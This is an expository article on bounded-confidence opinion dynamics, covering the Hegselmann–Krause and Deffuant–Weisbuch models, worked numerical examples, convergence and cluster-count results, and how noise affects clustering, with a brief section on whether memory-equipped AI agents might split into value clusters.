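# Bounded-confidence opinion dynamics and the splitting of agent populations into value clusters

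## The two models and what they predict

Bounded-confidence models describe mathematically how opinions change in a group whose members pay attention only to views already close to their own. They belong to opinion dynamics, a field in which mathematicians, sociologists and physicists study how repeated contact between individuals leads a population to agreement or lasting disagreement. Each agent holds an opinion on some question, usually represented by a number between 0 and 1. The confidence bound ε is the largest difference in opinion at which one agent still influences another. The two versions that dominate the literature are the Hegselmann–Krause (HK) model, in which all agents update their opinions at once, and the Deffuant–Weisbuch (DW) model, in which agents meet in random pairs. Their inventors had human experts and farmers in mind, but the rules depend only on the agents' opinions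 and the distances between them. One can therefore ask whether artificial agents that choose their contacts by similarity would also sort themselves into stable groups with different values.

### Averaging without a bound

Both models modify an older one, which the American statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974 as an account of how a panel of experts might pool its judgements. In each round every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everybody's opinions:

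$$x_i(t+1) = a_{i1}x_1(t) + a_{i2}x_2(t) + \dots + a_{in}x_n(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the opinion of agent i in round t, n is the number of agents, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. The weights are nonnegative and constant over time, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

Such a group nearly always ends in agreement. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, show that the group agrees from every starting point if and only if, after enough rounds, any two agents both put some weight, directly or through intermediaries, on a common third. If influence can travel from anyone to anyone, this condition holds except in some odd cases, such as two agents who each adopt the other's last opinion and so swap opinions forever. Disagreement can survive if the weights already divide the population. In Hegselmann and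 Krause's example of four agents, the first two average only with each other, as do the last two, and each pair reaches its own agreement.

A second way to keep disagreement alive is to tie agents to where they began. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, proposed a model in which the conditions that formed a person's first opinion go on acting on that person throughout the discussion. In the notation above, the rule is

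$$x_i(t+1) = g_i\,x_i(0) + (1-g_i)\,[a_{i1}x_1(t) + \dots + a_{in}x_n(t)]$$

where $g_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how firmly agent i holds to its initial opinion $x_i(0)$. With every $g_i$ at zero this is DeGroot's model again. Friedkin, a sociologist, and Johnsen, a mathematician, wanted one mechanism that would serve both the researchers who studied conformity and those who studied conflict, two camps whose separation they thought artificial. A four-person example of theirs, which Hegselmann and Krause reproduce, starts at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and settles at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Under plain averaging with the same weights all four would finish at 75, because the third person listens to nobody else.

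Neither model gives a good account of how a population comes to divide into camps. The social psychologist Robert Abelson noticed in 1964 that a very broad class of models led to universal agreement, and wondered "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" that studies of divided communities kept finding. *Bounded confidence opinion dynamics* (Bernardo, Altafini and colleagues, 2024) explains that linear models such as the two above can produce disagreement, but the clusters then usually depend on who gives weight to whom and hardly at all on the agents' initial opinions. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each agent often ends with an opinion of its own, so no camps form. Abelson suggested making the system nonlinear, which the confidence bound does by letting the weights depend on the opinions.

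### The Hegselmann–Krause rule

Ulrich Krause, a mathematician at Bremen, presented the model in 1997 and 2000 as a nonlinear successor to the consensus models. Rainer Hegselmann, a philosopher at Bayreuth, then explored it with him by computer simulation, and their joint paper of 2002 made it widely known. Their opening example is a group of experts whom the United Nations has asked to merge their estimates of the future world population into one figure, though they meant the model to cover whole societies too. The rule is

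$$H_i(t)=\{\,j : |x_i(t)-x_j(t)|\le\varepsilon\,\}, \qquad x_i(t+1) = \frac{\sum_{j\in H_i(t)} x_j(t)}{|H_i(t)|}$$

The set $H_i(t)$ contains every agent whose opinion in round t lies within ε of agent i's, including agent i itself, and $|H_i(t)|$ is the number of agents in the set. In each round, all agents simultaneously replace their opinions with the unweighted average of the opinions in their own sets. The sets may then change for the next round because the opinions have changed.

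A cluster is a group of agents who hold the same or nearly the same opinion and no longer respond to anyone outside the group. A final state with one cluster is called consensus, one with two clusters polarization, and one with three or more fragmentation. Hegselmann and Krause sometimes use "fragmentation" for the general case, with consensus and polarization as special cases. Two moderate clusters count as polarization if they are more than ε apart, so the term does not imply extremism.

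### Six agents worked by hand

Take six agents, A to F, at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with a confidence bound of 0.24. At first each agent hears only its immediate neighbours. Agent A averages 0 and 0.2 and moves to 0.1. Agent B averages 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and stays at 0.2. The later rounds follow in the same way:

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F | Gap between C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
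| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.767 | 0.850 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.261 | 0.411 | 0.589 | 0.739 | 0.808 | 0.178 |
| 4 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.363 | 0.637 | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.274 |
| 5 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.374 |

The middle pair, C and D, separates between rounds 3 and 4, just after moving closer together. By round 3, agent A has moved to within 0.219 of C, inside the 0.24 limit for influence. C's average now includes two agents below it and only one above, so its opinion drops to 0.363. D, in the mirror-image position, rises to 0.637. The gap between them is then 0.274, which is over the limit, so they stop influencing each other. One more round brings each group of three to a common opinion.

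Hegselmann and Krause found the same mechanism in their larger simulations. Agents at the edges have neighbours on one side only, so they move inward and bunch up. These dense patches then draw in agents from the thinly populated middle until the chain of contacts breaks. The chain can break even if it starts without a gap. Hegselmann and Krause remark that six agents spaced exactly ε apart fail to agree, whereas five agents with the same spacing succeed.

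When opinions lie on a single line and every agent has the same bound, such a break is permanent. Once no agent below the gap can hear any agent above it, the lower agents average only among themselves, and an average can never exceed the highest opinion among them. Likewise, the upper agents can never fall below the lowest opinion among them, so the gap can widen but never narrow.

Now give the same six agents a bound of 0.36:

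| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F | Gap between C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.367 | 0.633 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.236 |
| 5 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0 |
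| 6 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The group only narrowly reaches consensus here. In round 2 the middle pair is 0.35 apart, just inside the bound, and that one remaining link brings the two halves back together. With a bound of 0.34, the link would have failed and the group would have split permanently into clusters at 0.264 and 0.736, further apart than the camps that formed with a bound of 0.24. Smaller bounds generally leave more clusters, but there are exceptions. Hegselmann (2023), in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, corrects the earlier paper on this point and shows that increasing the bound can even break a consensus.

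### The Deffuant–Weisbuch rule

The second model came out of a project on European farm policy. Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, worked with funding from the European Commission on how farmers respond to agri-environmental measures, and Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2001), in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, name the move to environmentally friendly practices under the new Common Agricultural Policy as their motive. A farmer weighing such a change has an estimate of how worthwhile it is, which can shift by degrees, and talks it over with one acquaintance at a time. In each step the model draws two agents i and j at random. If their opinions differ by no more than ε, both move:

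$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mu\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad x_j \leftarrow x_j + \mu\,(x_i - x_j)$$

Both right-hand sides use the opinions from before the meeting. If those opinions differ by more than ε, neither agent changes its opinion. Otherwise, each agent moves toward the other by a fraction μ of the difference. This step size lies between 0 and 0.5, and at 0.5 the two agents meet in the middle.

Suppose ε is 0.24 and the model draws two agents with opinions 0.4 and 0.6. Their opinions differ by 0.2, which is less than ε, so they influence each other. If μ is 0.25, each moves toward the other by a quarter of the difference, to 0.45 and 0.55. If μ is 0.5, both move to 0.5. Agents at 0.2 and 0.6 would not move, because their opinions differ by more than ε.

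In a group this small, the outcome depends heavily on which agents happen to meet first. If the six agents from the earlier example follow this rule with μ at 0.5 and ε at 0.24, and C and D meet first, both move to 0.5, out of reach of B at 0.2 and E at 0.8. The group must then end as three pairs, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, whereas under the HK rule with the same bound it ended as two groups of three. If B and C meet first, they move to 0.3 and A stays alone at 0 permanently. Individual meetings matter much less in populations of a thousand or so. Deffuant and colleagues found that the outcome depends mainly on the threshold, while μ and population size affect only how long the process takes and how widely final opinions vary from run to run. A small μ also makes an agent more likely to end up in the cluster nearest to where it started, because no single meeting moves it far.

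Weisbuch and colleagues interpret the threshold in two ways. Agents whose opinions are far apart may not talk, because of conflicting interests, social pressure or a lack of understanding. Alternatively, the threshold represents an agent's uncertainty. The agent has a rough range for the right answer and disregards opinions outside it. The formula is the same under both interpretations, but testing them would require different evidence. It is hard to tell from agents' final opinions whether they never encountered distant views or encountered them and were unmoved.

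The two rules differ in who hears whom at one time. Lorenz (2007) calls this the communication regime in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*. An HK agent needs to know the opinions of everyone within its confidence bound in every round, while a DW agent needs only a partner. A DW meeting never changes the population's average opinion, because the two agents move by equal amounts in opposite directions. HK averaging can change it, except when the opinions start out symmetric around their mean, as with the six agents above.

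### Values as points in a space

A value profile is a list of numbers giving an agent's position on several value questions. An agent with the answers 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 is a point in a three-dimensional space. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Opinion dynamics* that researchers often formalize individual values in much the same way as opinions. One application to language models, *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), places simulated people on two axes from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. Both update rules apply to such points without change, given a way to measure the distance between two profiles.

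When opinions cover several issues, the choice of distance measure can affect which agents influence each other. Lorenz (2007), in *Fostering Consensus in Multidimensional Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, distinguishes agents who offset one issue against another, and so add up the differences over all the issues, from agents who do not, and so look only at the largest difference. Suppose one stranger disagrees with an agent by 0.3 on one question and agrees on two others, while a second stranger disagrees by 0.15 on all three. The first stranger is closer if the differences are added up (0.30 against 0.45), but the second is closer if only the largest difference counts (0.15 against 0.30). The same population can therefore have different circles of influence under the two measures, and no formula determines which one to use. In simulations with 200 agents, Lorenz also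 found that adding issues makes consensus harder when the issues are independent, but easier when they compete for a fixed budget, so that more for one means less for another.

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) points out that any joint distance also makes the issues interdependent. Two agents with nearly the same view of honesty may stop influencing each other on honesty because they are far apart on obedience to authority. This may well be realistic for values, but it is an assumption about the agents that would need its own evidence.

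Separation is less final when opinions have several dimensions than when they lie on a line. Suppose two agents are at (0.1, 0.26) and (0.1, 0.74), a third is at (0.55, 0.5), distance is measured in a straight line, and ε is 0.5. The third agent is 0.51 from each of the others, too far to interact with either. The first two are 0.48 apart, so under the HK rule they meet at (0.1, 0.5). That is only 0.45 from the third agent, so in the next round all three agree at (0.25, 0.5). Two groups with different value profiles may therefore still merge even if they are out of contact at one moment.

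Agents whose bounds differ may never come to rest. Proskurnikov and Zabarianska (2026), in *Cycles of Arbitrary Period in Multidimensional Heterogeneous Hegselmann–Krause Dynamics*, give an example with five agents and three issues, where distance is the sum of the differences on each issue. Four agents sit at (0, 0, 0), (9, 0, 0), (0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 9) with bounds of 2, too small to include any other agent. The fifth has a bound of 10.5 and starts at (1, 1, 1), where all four are within reach, so it moves to the average of the five, (2, 2, 2). Three of the four are then 11 away and out of reach. The fifth agent averages with the one at the origin, returns to (1, 1, 1), and repeats the cycle forever. If all agents have the same bound, the population always settles after finitely many rounds, whatever the distance measure.

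The more serious doubt is whether values can be averaged. In a survey of the two models, Lorenz states that they suit matters in which a compromise in the middle is always possible, such as prices, tax rates and economic forecasts. It is less clear that an opinion of 0.5 on whether the state may execute murderers is a halfway point between the two sides. Deffuant and colleagues tried a version for such cases, in which each agent holds a list of yes-or-no opinions. Two agents interact only if they disagree on few enough of them, and one may then persuade the other on a disputed item. Clusters formed here as well, but their lists of answers were unrelated rather than opposite, so the population did not divide along a single line between two sides.

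Values that someone holds as absolute raise another difficulty. Modellers represent an agent who will never give way by setting its confidence bound to zero or fixing its position. This captures the refusal to move, but not the belief that even a small departure from the value is a violation, because the models treat small differences as the least important. Values also come with reasons and implications, so moving on one question may commit an agent to moving on another. For this reason, Riegler and Douven (2009), in *Extending the Hegselmann–Krause Model III*, replaced the single number with a set of logically connected beliefs. A list of separate numbers has no such connections, and averaging two coherent profiles may produce a position that nobody could coherently defend. The models still have some use for studying values, but a cluster of similar questionnaire scores is weaker evidence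 of a shared outlook than the closeness of the scores suggests.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

Many AI agents now keep text from earlier interactions and read what other agents write, so their later behaviour can depend on whom they have encountered. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that stored information about a user had medium to large effects on how language models reasoned about questions without a checkable answer. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased memories also changed the settings agents chose when they used software tools, while neutral memories had little effect. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers put agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they commented on posts and replied to one another. If software selects an agent's memories or reading by their similarity to its current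 work, similar views may reach it more easily than distant ones, which resembles a confidence bound, at least in form. Both models also assume that the agent moves toward views near its own and ignores distant ones, and experiments have to establish whether language models do this.

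## How tolerance sets the number of groups

In the worked example above, six agents split at a confidence bound of 0.24 and agreed at 0.36. Mathematicians have proved much about how such populations settle, including which final states can last, but they have no general formula for how many clusters a given set of starting opinions will produce. For large populations, researchers find that number by simulation, and nearly all of the simulations start with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1.

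### Why Hegselmann–Krause agents come to rest

On a single question, HK agents with the same bound never change places. The set of opinions a higher agent averages can differ from a lower agent's only in leaving out some of the lowest opinions and adding some that are higher than all those the lower agent counts. Neither change can reduce the average, so the lower agent cannot overtake the higher one. Two agents who reach the same opinion average the same set of opinions from then on, so they stay together.

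At any moment the population consists of one or more chains, in which each agent lies within ε of the next. Chains can break but never join, because a gap wider than ε never closes. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* uses these facts to show that the process must stop. In any two consecutive rounds, an unfinished chain collapses to a single opinion, breaks, or shortens by at least ε/n², where n is the number of agents. The lowest agent in a long chain is too far from the top to be influenced by it directly, but some agent within ε of the lowest is influenced by one further up. This upward pull takes two rounds to reach the lowest agent, and each round of averaging weakens it by at most a factor of n, which is why the bound has n² in the denominator.

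Among n agents there can be at most n−1 collapses and n−1 breaks. The chains together are at most (n−1)ε long at the start, which leaves room for (n−1)n² shortenings. Allowing two rounds for each event, the process stops within

$$2\,[\,(n-1)n^2 + 2(n-1)\,]$$

rounds, or roughly 2n³. For seven agents the limit is 612 rounds.

Real processes are far quicker. Kurz (2025), in *Equivalent bounded confidence processes*, found the exact maximum for small groups. Opinions affect the course of a process only by determining who hears whom, and a fixed number of agents allows only finitely many such patterns. Kurz lists these patterns and finds which sequences of them can occur by using linear programming, a standard method for deciding whether a set of inequalities has a solution. The results therefore cover every possible starting position, not only those tried in a simulation.

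| Number of agents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most rounds before the process stops | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 | – | – | – |
| Most final clusters from one unbroken chain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Seven agents need at most 12 rounds, about a fiftieth of the general limit. The exact maximum for large groups is unknown. Some starting positions, such as a dumbbell with a crowd at each end of a long, thin chain, take a number of rounds proportional to n². The worst case lies between n² and n³, and Kurz's November 2026 revision gives no narrower range.

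The bottom row of the table shows how far a connected group can split. Four agents in an unbroken chain always agree, but seven can end in three clusters. This happens with a bound of 0.25 when two agents start at 0, one each at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and two at 1. The agent at 0.25 has both agents at 0 within its bound but only one agent above it, so it moves down to 0.1875. Its counterpart at 0.75 moves up to 0.8125. The agent at 0.5 has not moved and now has no neighbours within its bound, so it stays alone between two groups of three. Kurz constructs larger examples in which the number of clusters comes close to half the number of agents, and conjectures that no larger share is possible in the long run. These starting positions must be carefully arranged, so they show how much splitting is possible but do not describe a typical population.

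For value profiles with several questions, the best known general limit for straight-line distance rises to about 2n⁴ rounds. The process is guaranteed to stop in finite time only if every agent can see every other. Molignini (2025), in *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks*, cites a proof by Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri that, on any connected network with at least one missing link, the process never stops for some starting opinions. For example, if three agents are linked in a row, with no link between the two at the ends, and all are within each other's bounds, their opinions can approach a common value forever without reaching it.

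### Random meetings and unequal bounds

When all bounds are equal, a DW meeting leaves the population's average opinion unchanged, but it can change the sum of the squared opinions. Multiplying out the update rule shows that each meeting within the bound lowers that sum by

$$2\mu(1-\mu)(x_i-x_j)^2$$

A sum of squares cannot fall below zero, so agents can compromise across a difference of any fixed size only a limited number of times. Because every pair keeps being drawn at random, no pair can stay forever at a substantial difference that is within the bound. With probability one, any two agents eventually either approach the same opinion or stand more than ε apart. Exceptions, such as a run in which the same pair meets forever, have a total probability of zero. Lorenz notes in his 2007 survey that opinions usually approach their final values without reaching them in finite time.

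The argument fails when agents have different bounds. Suppose two agents hold opinions of 0.4 and 0.6, with bounds of 0.3 and 0.1, and μ is 0.5. Only the first agent updates, moving to 0.5, so the average of the two rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Convergence in such populations was a conjecture supported by simulations until Chen, Su and colleagues (2019) published *Convergence Properties of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model*. They proved that, for step sizes of at least 0.5, opinions converge with probability one, and any two final opinions either coincide or differ by more than the larger of the two agents' bounds.

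For any set of opinions, their proof constructs a finite list of meetings that separates the population into groups whose members all listen to one another and to nobody else. Random draws will eventually produce such a list because each meeting on it has a fixed chance of coming next. This shows that the population settles but is of little use for predicting when. For ten agents with bounds between 0.1 and 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, the formula allows a list of up to 11,664 meetings, each with a chance of one in 45.

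The original model uses step sizes between 0 and 0.5, and the theorem's condition on the step size limits it to the top end of that range. Below 0.5, two agents can keep approaching each other without ever meeting or crossing, so the finite list of meetings may not exist. Chen and colleagues give an example with three agents in which their method fails even though the opinions converge.

Less is certain about the HK model with unequal bounds. For example, if two agents are at 0 and 0.6 with bounds of 0.1, and a third is at 0.45 with a bound of 0.5, both of the others influence the third. It moves to 0.35, then 0.317, then 0.306, approaching 0.3 but never reaching it, and it never influences the others. So the process need not stop in finite time, and an agent may end up between two groups while both still influence it. Under the DW rule with a step size of 0.5, a single meeting with the agent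 at 0.6 would move the third agent from 0.45 to 0.525, close enough for the two to influence each other.

When Chen and colleagues wrote, it was still a conjecture that HK opinions on a single question always converge if agents have unequal bounds. They knew of a proof, by Chazelle and Wang, only for populations in which every agent's bound is either zero or a shared positive value. In 2026, Proskurnikov and Zabarianska published an example with three questions in which opinions cycle endlessly. It rules out a general convergence theorem for value profiles with several questions but does not settle the single-question case.

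### Which clusters would survive a newcomer

Two clusters slightly more than ε apart have stopped influencing each other, but one new agent between them may be enough to bring them together. Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *On Krause's Multi-Agent Consensus Model With State-Dependent Connectivity*, made this into a test for the HK model. Add an agent of very small weight to a population at rest and let the process run again. The final state is stable if the disturbance stays negligible wherever the newcomer starts. They proved that, apart from borderline cases of exact equality, this holds if and only if every two clusters are further apart than

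$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{m}{M}\right)$$

where m is the size of the smaller cluster and M the size of the larger.

The formula follows from the newcomer's first move. If it hears both clusters, which are a distance D apart, it moves to their weighted average. This point is nearer the larger cluster and D·M/(m+M) from the smaller one. If that distance is at most ε, the newcomer still hears both clusters and keeps pulling them together. Otherwise, it loses contact with the smaller cluster and joins the larger.

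Suppose ε is 0.2 and the clusters have 60 and 30 members. To be sure of staying separate when one agent is added, they need to be more than 0.2 × (1 + 30/60) = 0.3 apart. If the 60 are at 0.3 and the 30 at 0.58, the gap is 0.28, and the clusters would stay apart forever if left alone. Now suppose one agent is added at 0.44. After one round the new agent is at 0.394, the large cluster at 0.302 and the small one at 0.575. The new agent is 0.182 from the small cluster, so it is still within ε of both clusters. The gap between the clusters shrinks by a little under 3 per cent in each later round. After 13 rounds it is below 0.2, and one round later all 91 agents share an opinion of about 0.38.

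Suppose instead that the 30 agents start at 0.65, which is 0.35 from the large cluster, and the newcomer starts at 0.47. The newcomer moves to 0.417, which leaves it 0.227 from the small cluster, too far to be influenced by it. It then joins the cluster of 60, and the two clusters settle at about 0.305 and 0.644, almost where they began.

Two clusters of equal size need the greatest separation, 2ε, because a newcomer between them stays near the middle. A small minority can survive just beyond ε from a large majority, since the majority absorbs any newcomer at once. On a platform that new agents keep joining, the relative size of two groups therefore matters as much as the distance between their views. But the test covers only one newcomer with very little weight. A steady supply of agents in the middle, or random changes of opinion, could still merge clusters that pass it.

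Some final states fail the test, but *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* reports that this is unusual in experiments with random starting opinions.

### Counting the clusters

Simulations of the DW model support the rule of thumb that the number of major clusters is about the whole-number part of 1/(2ε). A bound of 0.3 gives one cluster, 0.2 gives two and 0.1 gives five. The reasoning is that a cluster can gather agents from up to ε away on either side, so it takes up about 2ε of a range of length 1.

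More precise calculations follow the share of the population at each opinion instead of individual agents, which amounts to assuming an infinite population. Lorenz reports that the pattern of clusters in these calculations seems to repeat each time 1/(2ε) grows by about 2.155. Each repetition adds two major clusters, so neighbouring major clusters lie slightly more than 2ε apart. Nobody has proved that the pattern continues.

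The rule overestimates the number of clusters in the HK model. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* compares it with runs that all start from the same 100 opinions:

| Confidence bound ε | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(2ε), rounded | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Clusters in the HK run | 7 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Wider spacing explains part of the shortfall. In *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, Lorenz (2006) calculated how clusters form when opinions range from zero upward without limit. Clusters broke off one after another from the lower end, spaced about 2.2 to 2.3 times the confidence bound apart. The remaining difference is unsurprising in a single set of 100 opinions, where one link can decide whether two groups merge.

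The DW model also produces minor clusters, which are tiny groups at the ends of the range and between the major clusters. Random meetings make some of these groups likely, because an agent near 0 that has no suitable meeting early on stays where it is while its neighbours move toward the middle. By the time it is chosen for a meeting, they may all be outside its tolerance. In simulations of ordinary size, minor clusters often consist of one agent or fail to appear, and the model's inventors did not count clusters with a single member. Minor clusters also appear in calculations for unlimited populations, so they are a regular feature of the model rather than an accident of small samples. A smaller step size makes them smaller. The HK model has none in the corresponding calculation, probably because every agent moves in every round, so none is left behind in this way.

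### Why published consensus thresholds differ

Published values for the confidence bound at which a population reaches consensus in the DW model range from about 0.27 to 1, mainly because researchers were asking different questions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that, if starting opinions can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, consensus is certain only if the largest bound in the population is at least 1. With any smaller bound, there is a small chance that one agent starts near 0 and all the others near 1, so that it never interacts with them. In a very large population this is practically impossible, and a bound of 0.5 is enough for everyone to agree. Below 0.5, minor clusters appear at the extremes, but nearly all agents still share one opinion. The large central cluster splits in two only when the bound falls to about 0.27. Researchers will therefore report a consensus threshold of about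 0.27 if they ignore the minor clusters and 0.5 if they count them.

For the HK model, the usual figure is about 0.2, and much of the variation comes from the population size and the method of calculation. Lorenz finds 0.19 when he divides the range into 1,001 opinion classes, while an earlier calculation with 1,000 classes gave 0.22. The earlier calculation also treated time as continuous, which may explain part of the difference, but it does matter whether the number of classes is odd or even. An odd number puts one class exactly in the middle, and its agents always move together, whereas an even number splits the central agents between two classes, which can separate more easily.

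Small populations need more tolerance to reach agreement. In Molignini's simulations with 50 agents, all in contact with one another, the change from many groups to agreement centres on a bound of about 0.25, and it moves toward 0.2 as the population grows. This gradual decline in the required bound once led Hegselmann to suggest that, for any bound, evenly spaced agents might always agree if there were enough of them. Lorenz's calculations for opinions that extend without limit make this unlikely but do not disprove it. Clusters continued to break off at every bound he tried, up to 500 times the spacing between agents.

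The threshold also depends on the network of contacts between agents. According to Lorenz's survey, the HK threshold stays near 0.2 only if the average number of contacts grows with the population. If agents keep a fixed number of contacts while the population grows, the threshold rises to 0.5. Here too, consensus means that everyone agrees. Molignini cites simulations by Schawe, Fontaine and Hernández in which a weaker form of consensus, one dominant cluster, appeared at arbitrarily small bounds. These simulations used large scale-free networks, where a few agents have very many contacts and some links are likely to connect groups with different opinions.

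| Model and population | What counts as consensus | Bound required |
|---|---|---|
| DW, any finite number of agents, random start | Everyone agrees, with certainty | 1 |
| DW, very large population | Everyone agrees | 0.5 |
| DW, very large population | One major cluster, stragglers ignored | about 0.27 |
| HK, 50 agents, all in contact | At least 90 per cent agree | about 0.25 |
| HK, very large population, all in contact | Everyone agrees | about 0.2 |
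| HK, very large population, fixed number of contacts | Everyone agrees | about 0.5 |

These thresholds all assume that starting opinions are spread roughly evenly. A population that starts in two dense groups can remain divided at much larger bounds. For example, groups at 0.1 and 0.9 with nobody between them will never influence each other at a bound of 0.7. The thresholds are therefore poor guides to AI agents copied from a few language models, whose starting opinions may be bunched together.

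### How more tolerance can produce less agreement

In the table of HK runs above, raising the bound from 0.05 to 0.06 increases the number of clusters from seven to eight, and raising it from 0.11 to 0.12 increases the number from three to four. Six agents are enough to show why. Place A to F at 0, 0.05, 0.45, 0.55, 0.95 and 1, and apply the HK rule with three different bounds:

| Bound | Agents that C hears at first | C after one round | Gap between C and D after one round | Final state |
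|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | B, C, D | 0.350 | 0.300 | Consensus at 0.5 after six rounds |
| 0.46 | A, B, C, D | 0.263 | 0.475 | Two clusters, at 0.199 and 0.801 |
| 0.48 | A, B, C, D | 0.263 | 0.475 | Consensus at 0.5 after four rounds |

With a tolerance of 0.42, agent C at 0.45 cannot hear agent A at 0, so C moves down only a little and keeps its link to D. With a tolerance of 0.46, C can hear A, and including A's extreme opinion in its average pulls C away from the middle. The same happens to D on the other side, and C and D lose contact. With a tolerance of 0.48, C makes the same first move, but the bound is now just wide enough to preserve the link. More tolerance thus lets agents hear across larger gaps, but it also exposes moderates to distant members of their own side, which can widen the gap in the middle.

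According to Kurz, Hegselmann's 2023 reassessment of the model includes several more dramatic cases, in which a slight increase in the bound turns consensus into three clusters from the same starting positions. Hegselmann also conjectured, and Kurz proved, that for any given starting opinions the possible bounds fall into finitely many intervals, and that the whole process is identical for all bounds within an interval. This is because the bound only determines which agents take account of which others, and a process that stops after a limited number of rounds leaves finitely many possibilities. For four agents at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the process changes only when the bound reaches 1/3, 13/36, 1/2, 2/3 and 1.

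Such exact switching points make predictions for small groups sensitive to measurement error. Kurz considers four agents about one unit apart, with a bound of about one unit, and supposes that each of these numbers may be off by a tenth of a unit. The final number of clusters can then be anything from one to four. More precise measurements or more agents would narrow the range. But an error of this size would make the model's forecast worthless for a team of four AI agents whose opinions come from a questionnaire.

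The effect persists in large populations. With an even spread of opinions, Lorenz found consensus at a bound of 0.3, but at 0.19 opinions split into two large clusters with a small one between them. Between 0.174 and 0.152, the outcome switched irregularly between consensus and three clusters. Below 0.152 there were three clusters again, until the central one split at 0.1.

The return of consensus depends on a few agents in intermediate positions. By about the eighth round, most of the population has formed three large blocks, but a small group remains on each side of the central block, within reach of both the centre and one of the outer blocks. Like the newcomer in the stability test, these small groups draw the large blocks together, but so slowly that the population could look permanently divided for a long time before it agreed. In one of Lorenz's later calculations, a process took 21,431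 rounds to finish. He traces the small groups to a slight rise in density that runs ahead of each cluster as it forms, but does not explain why the rise occurs.

The result also depends on the number of agents. In Lorenz's simulations of evenly spaced individual agents, consensus returned with 1,001 agents but not with 101. The 1,001-agent runs also contain mathematically impossible asymmetries, which he attributes to rounding errors. The general pattern appears in both the simulations and the calculation for an unlimited population, but the exact boundaries are less reliable.

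More contacts can also reduce agreement while tolerance stays the same. Molignini ran the HK model on 1,000 random networks for each combination of settings, with 50 to 500 agents, and varied the number of links from barely enough to connect everyone up to a link between every pair. Near a bound of 0.2, adding links to a sparse network at first helped one opinion to dominate, but adding more broke the population up again. With 200 agents and only 5 per cent of the possible extra links, a majority of at least 60 per cent could form at a bound of 0.13, well below the usual threshold. In sparse networks, however, a few agents remained outside the dominant cluster even at large bounds, so the population did not reach complete agreement.

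Molignini suggests that dense links strengthen local islands of opinion. Another possibility is that agents with few contacts move inward more slowly and so remain in the middle as bridges, much like the small groups in Lorenz's calculations. The simulations do not distinguish between these explanations. As the population grows, the effect appears only in increasingly sparse networks.

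## Simulations with noise, stubborn agents and filtered contacts

In the basic models, separate clusters last because agents more than ε apart never influence each other and only other agents can change an opinion. People and software both break these rules, so modellers have tested whether clusters survive when opinions sometimes change at random, when agents occasionally listen to distant views or differ in tolerance, and when some agents never change their opinions. They have also tested filters that decide which agents meet.

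### Small random shifts

Su, Chen and Hong (2015), in *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, added a random number to each HK update:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|H_i(t)|}\sum_{j\in H_i(t)} x_j(t) + \xi_i(t+1)$$

The shift $\xi_i$ averages zero and takes a new value for every agent in every round. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. In one simulation, 20 agents with a bound of 0.2 formed three groups without noise. With shifts of up to 0.02 (a tenth of the bound) in either direction, all 20 merged into one group.

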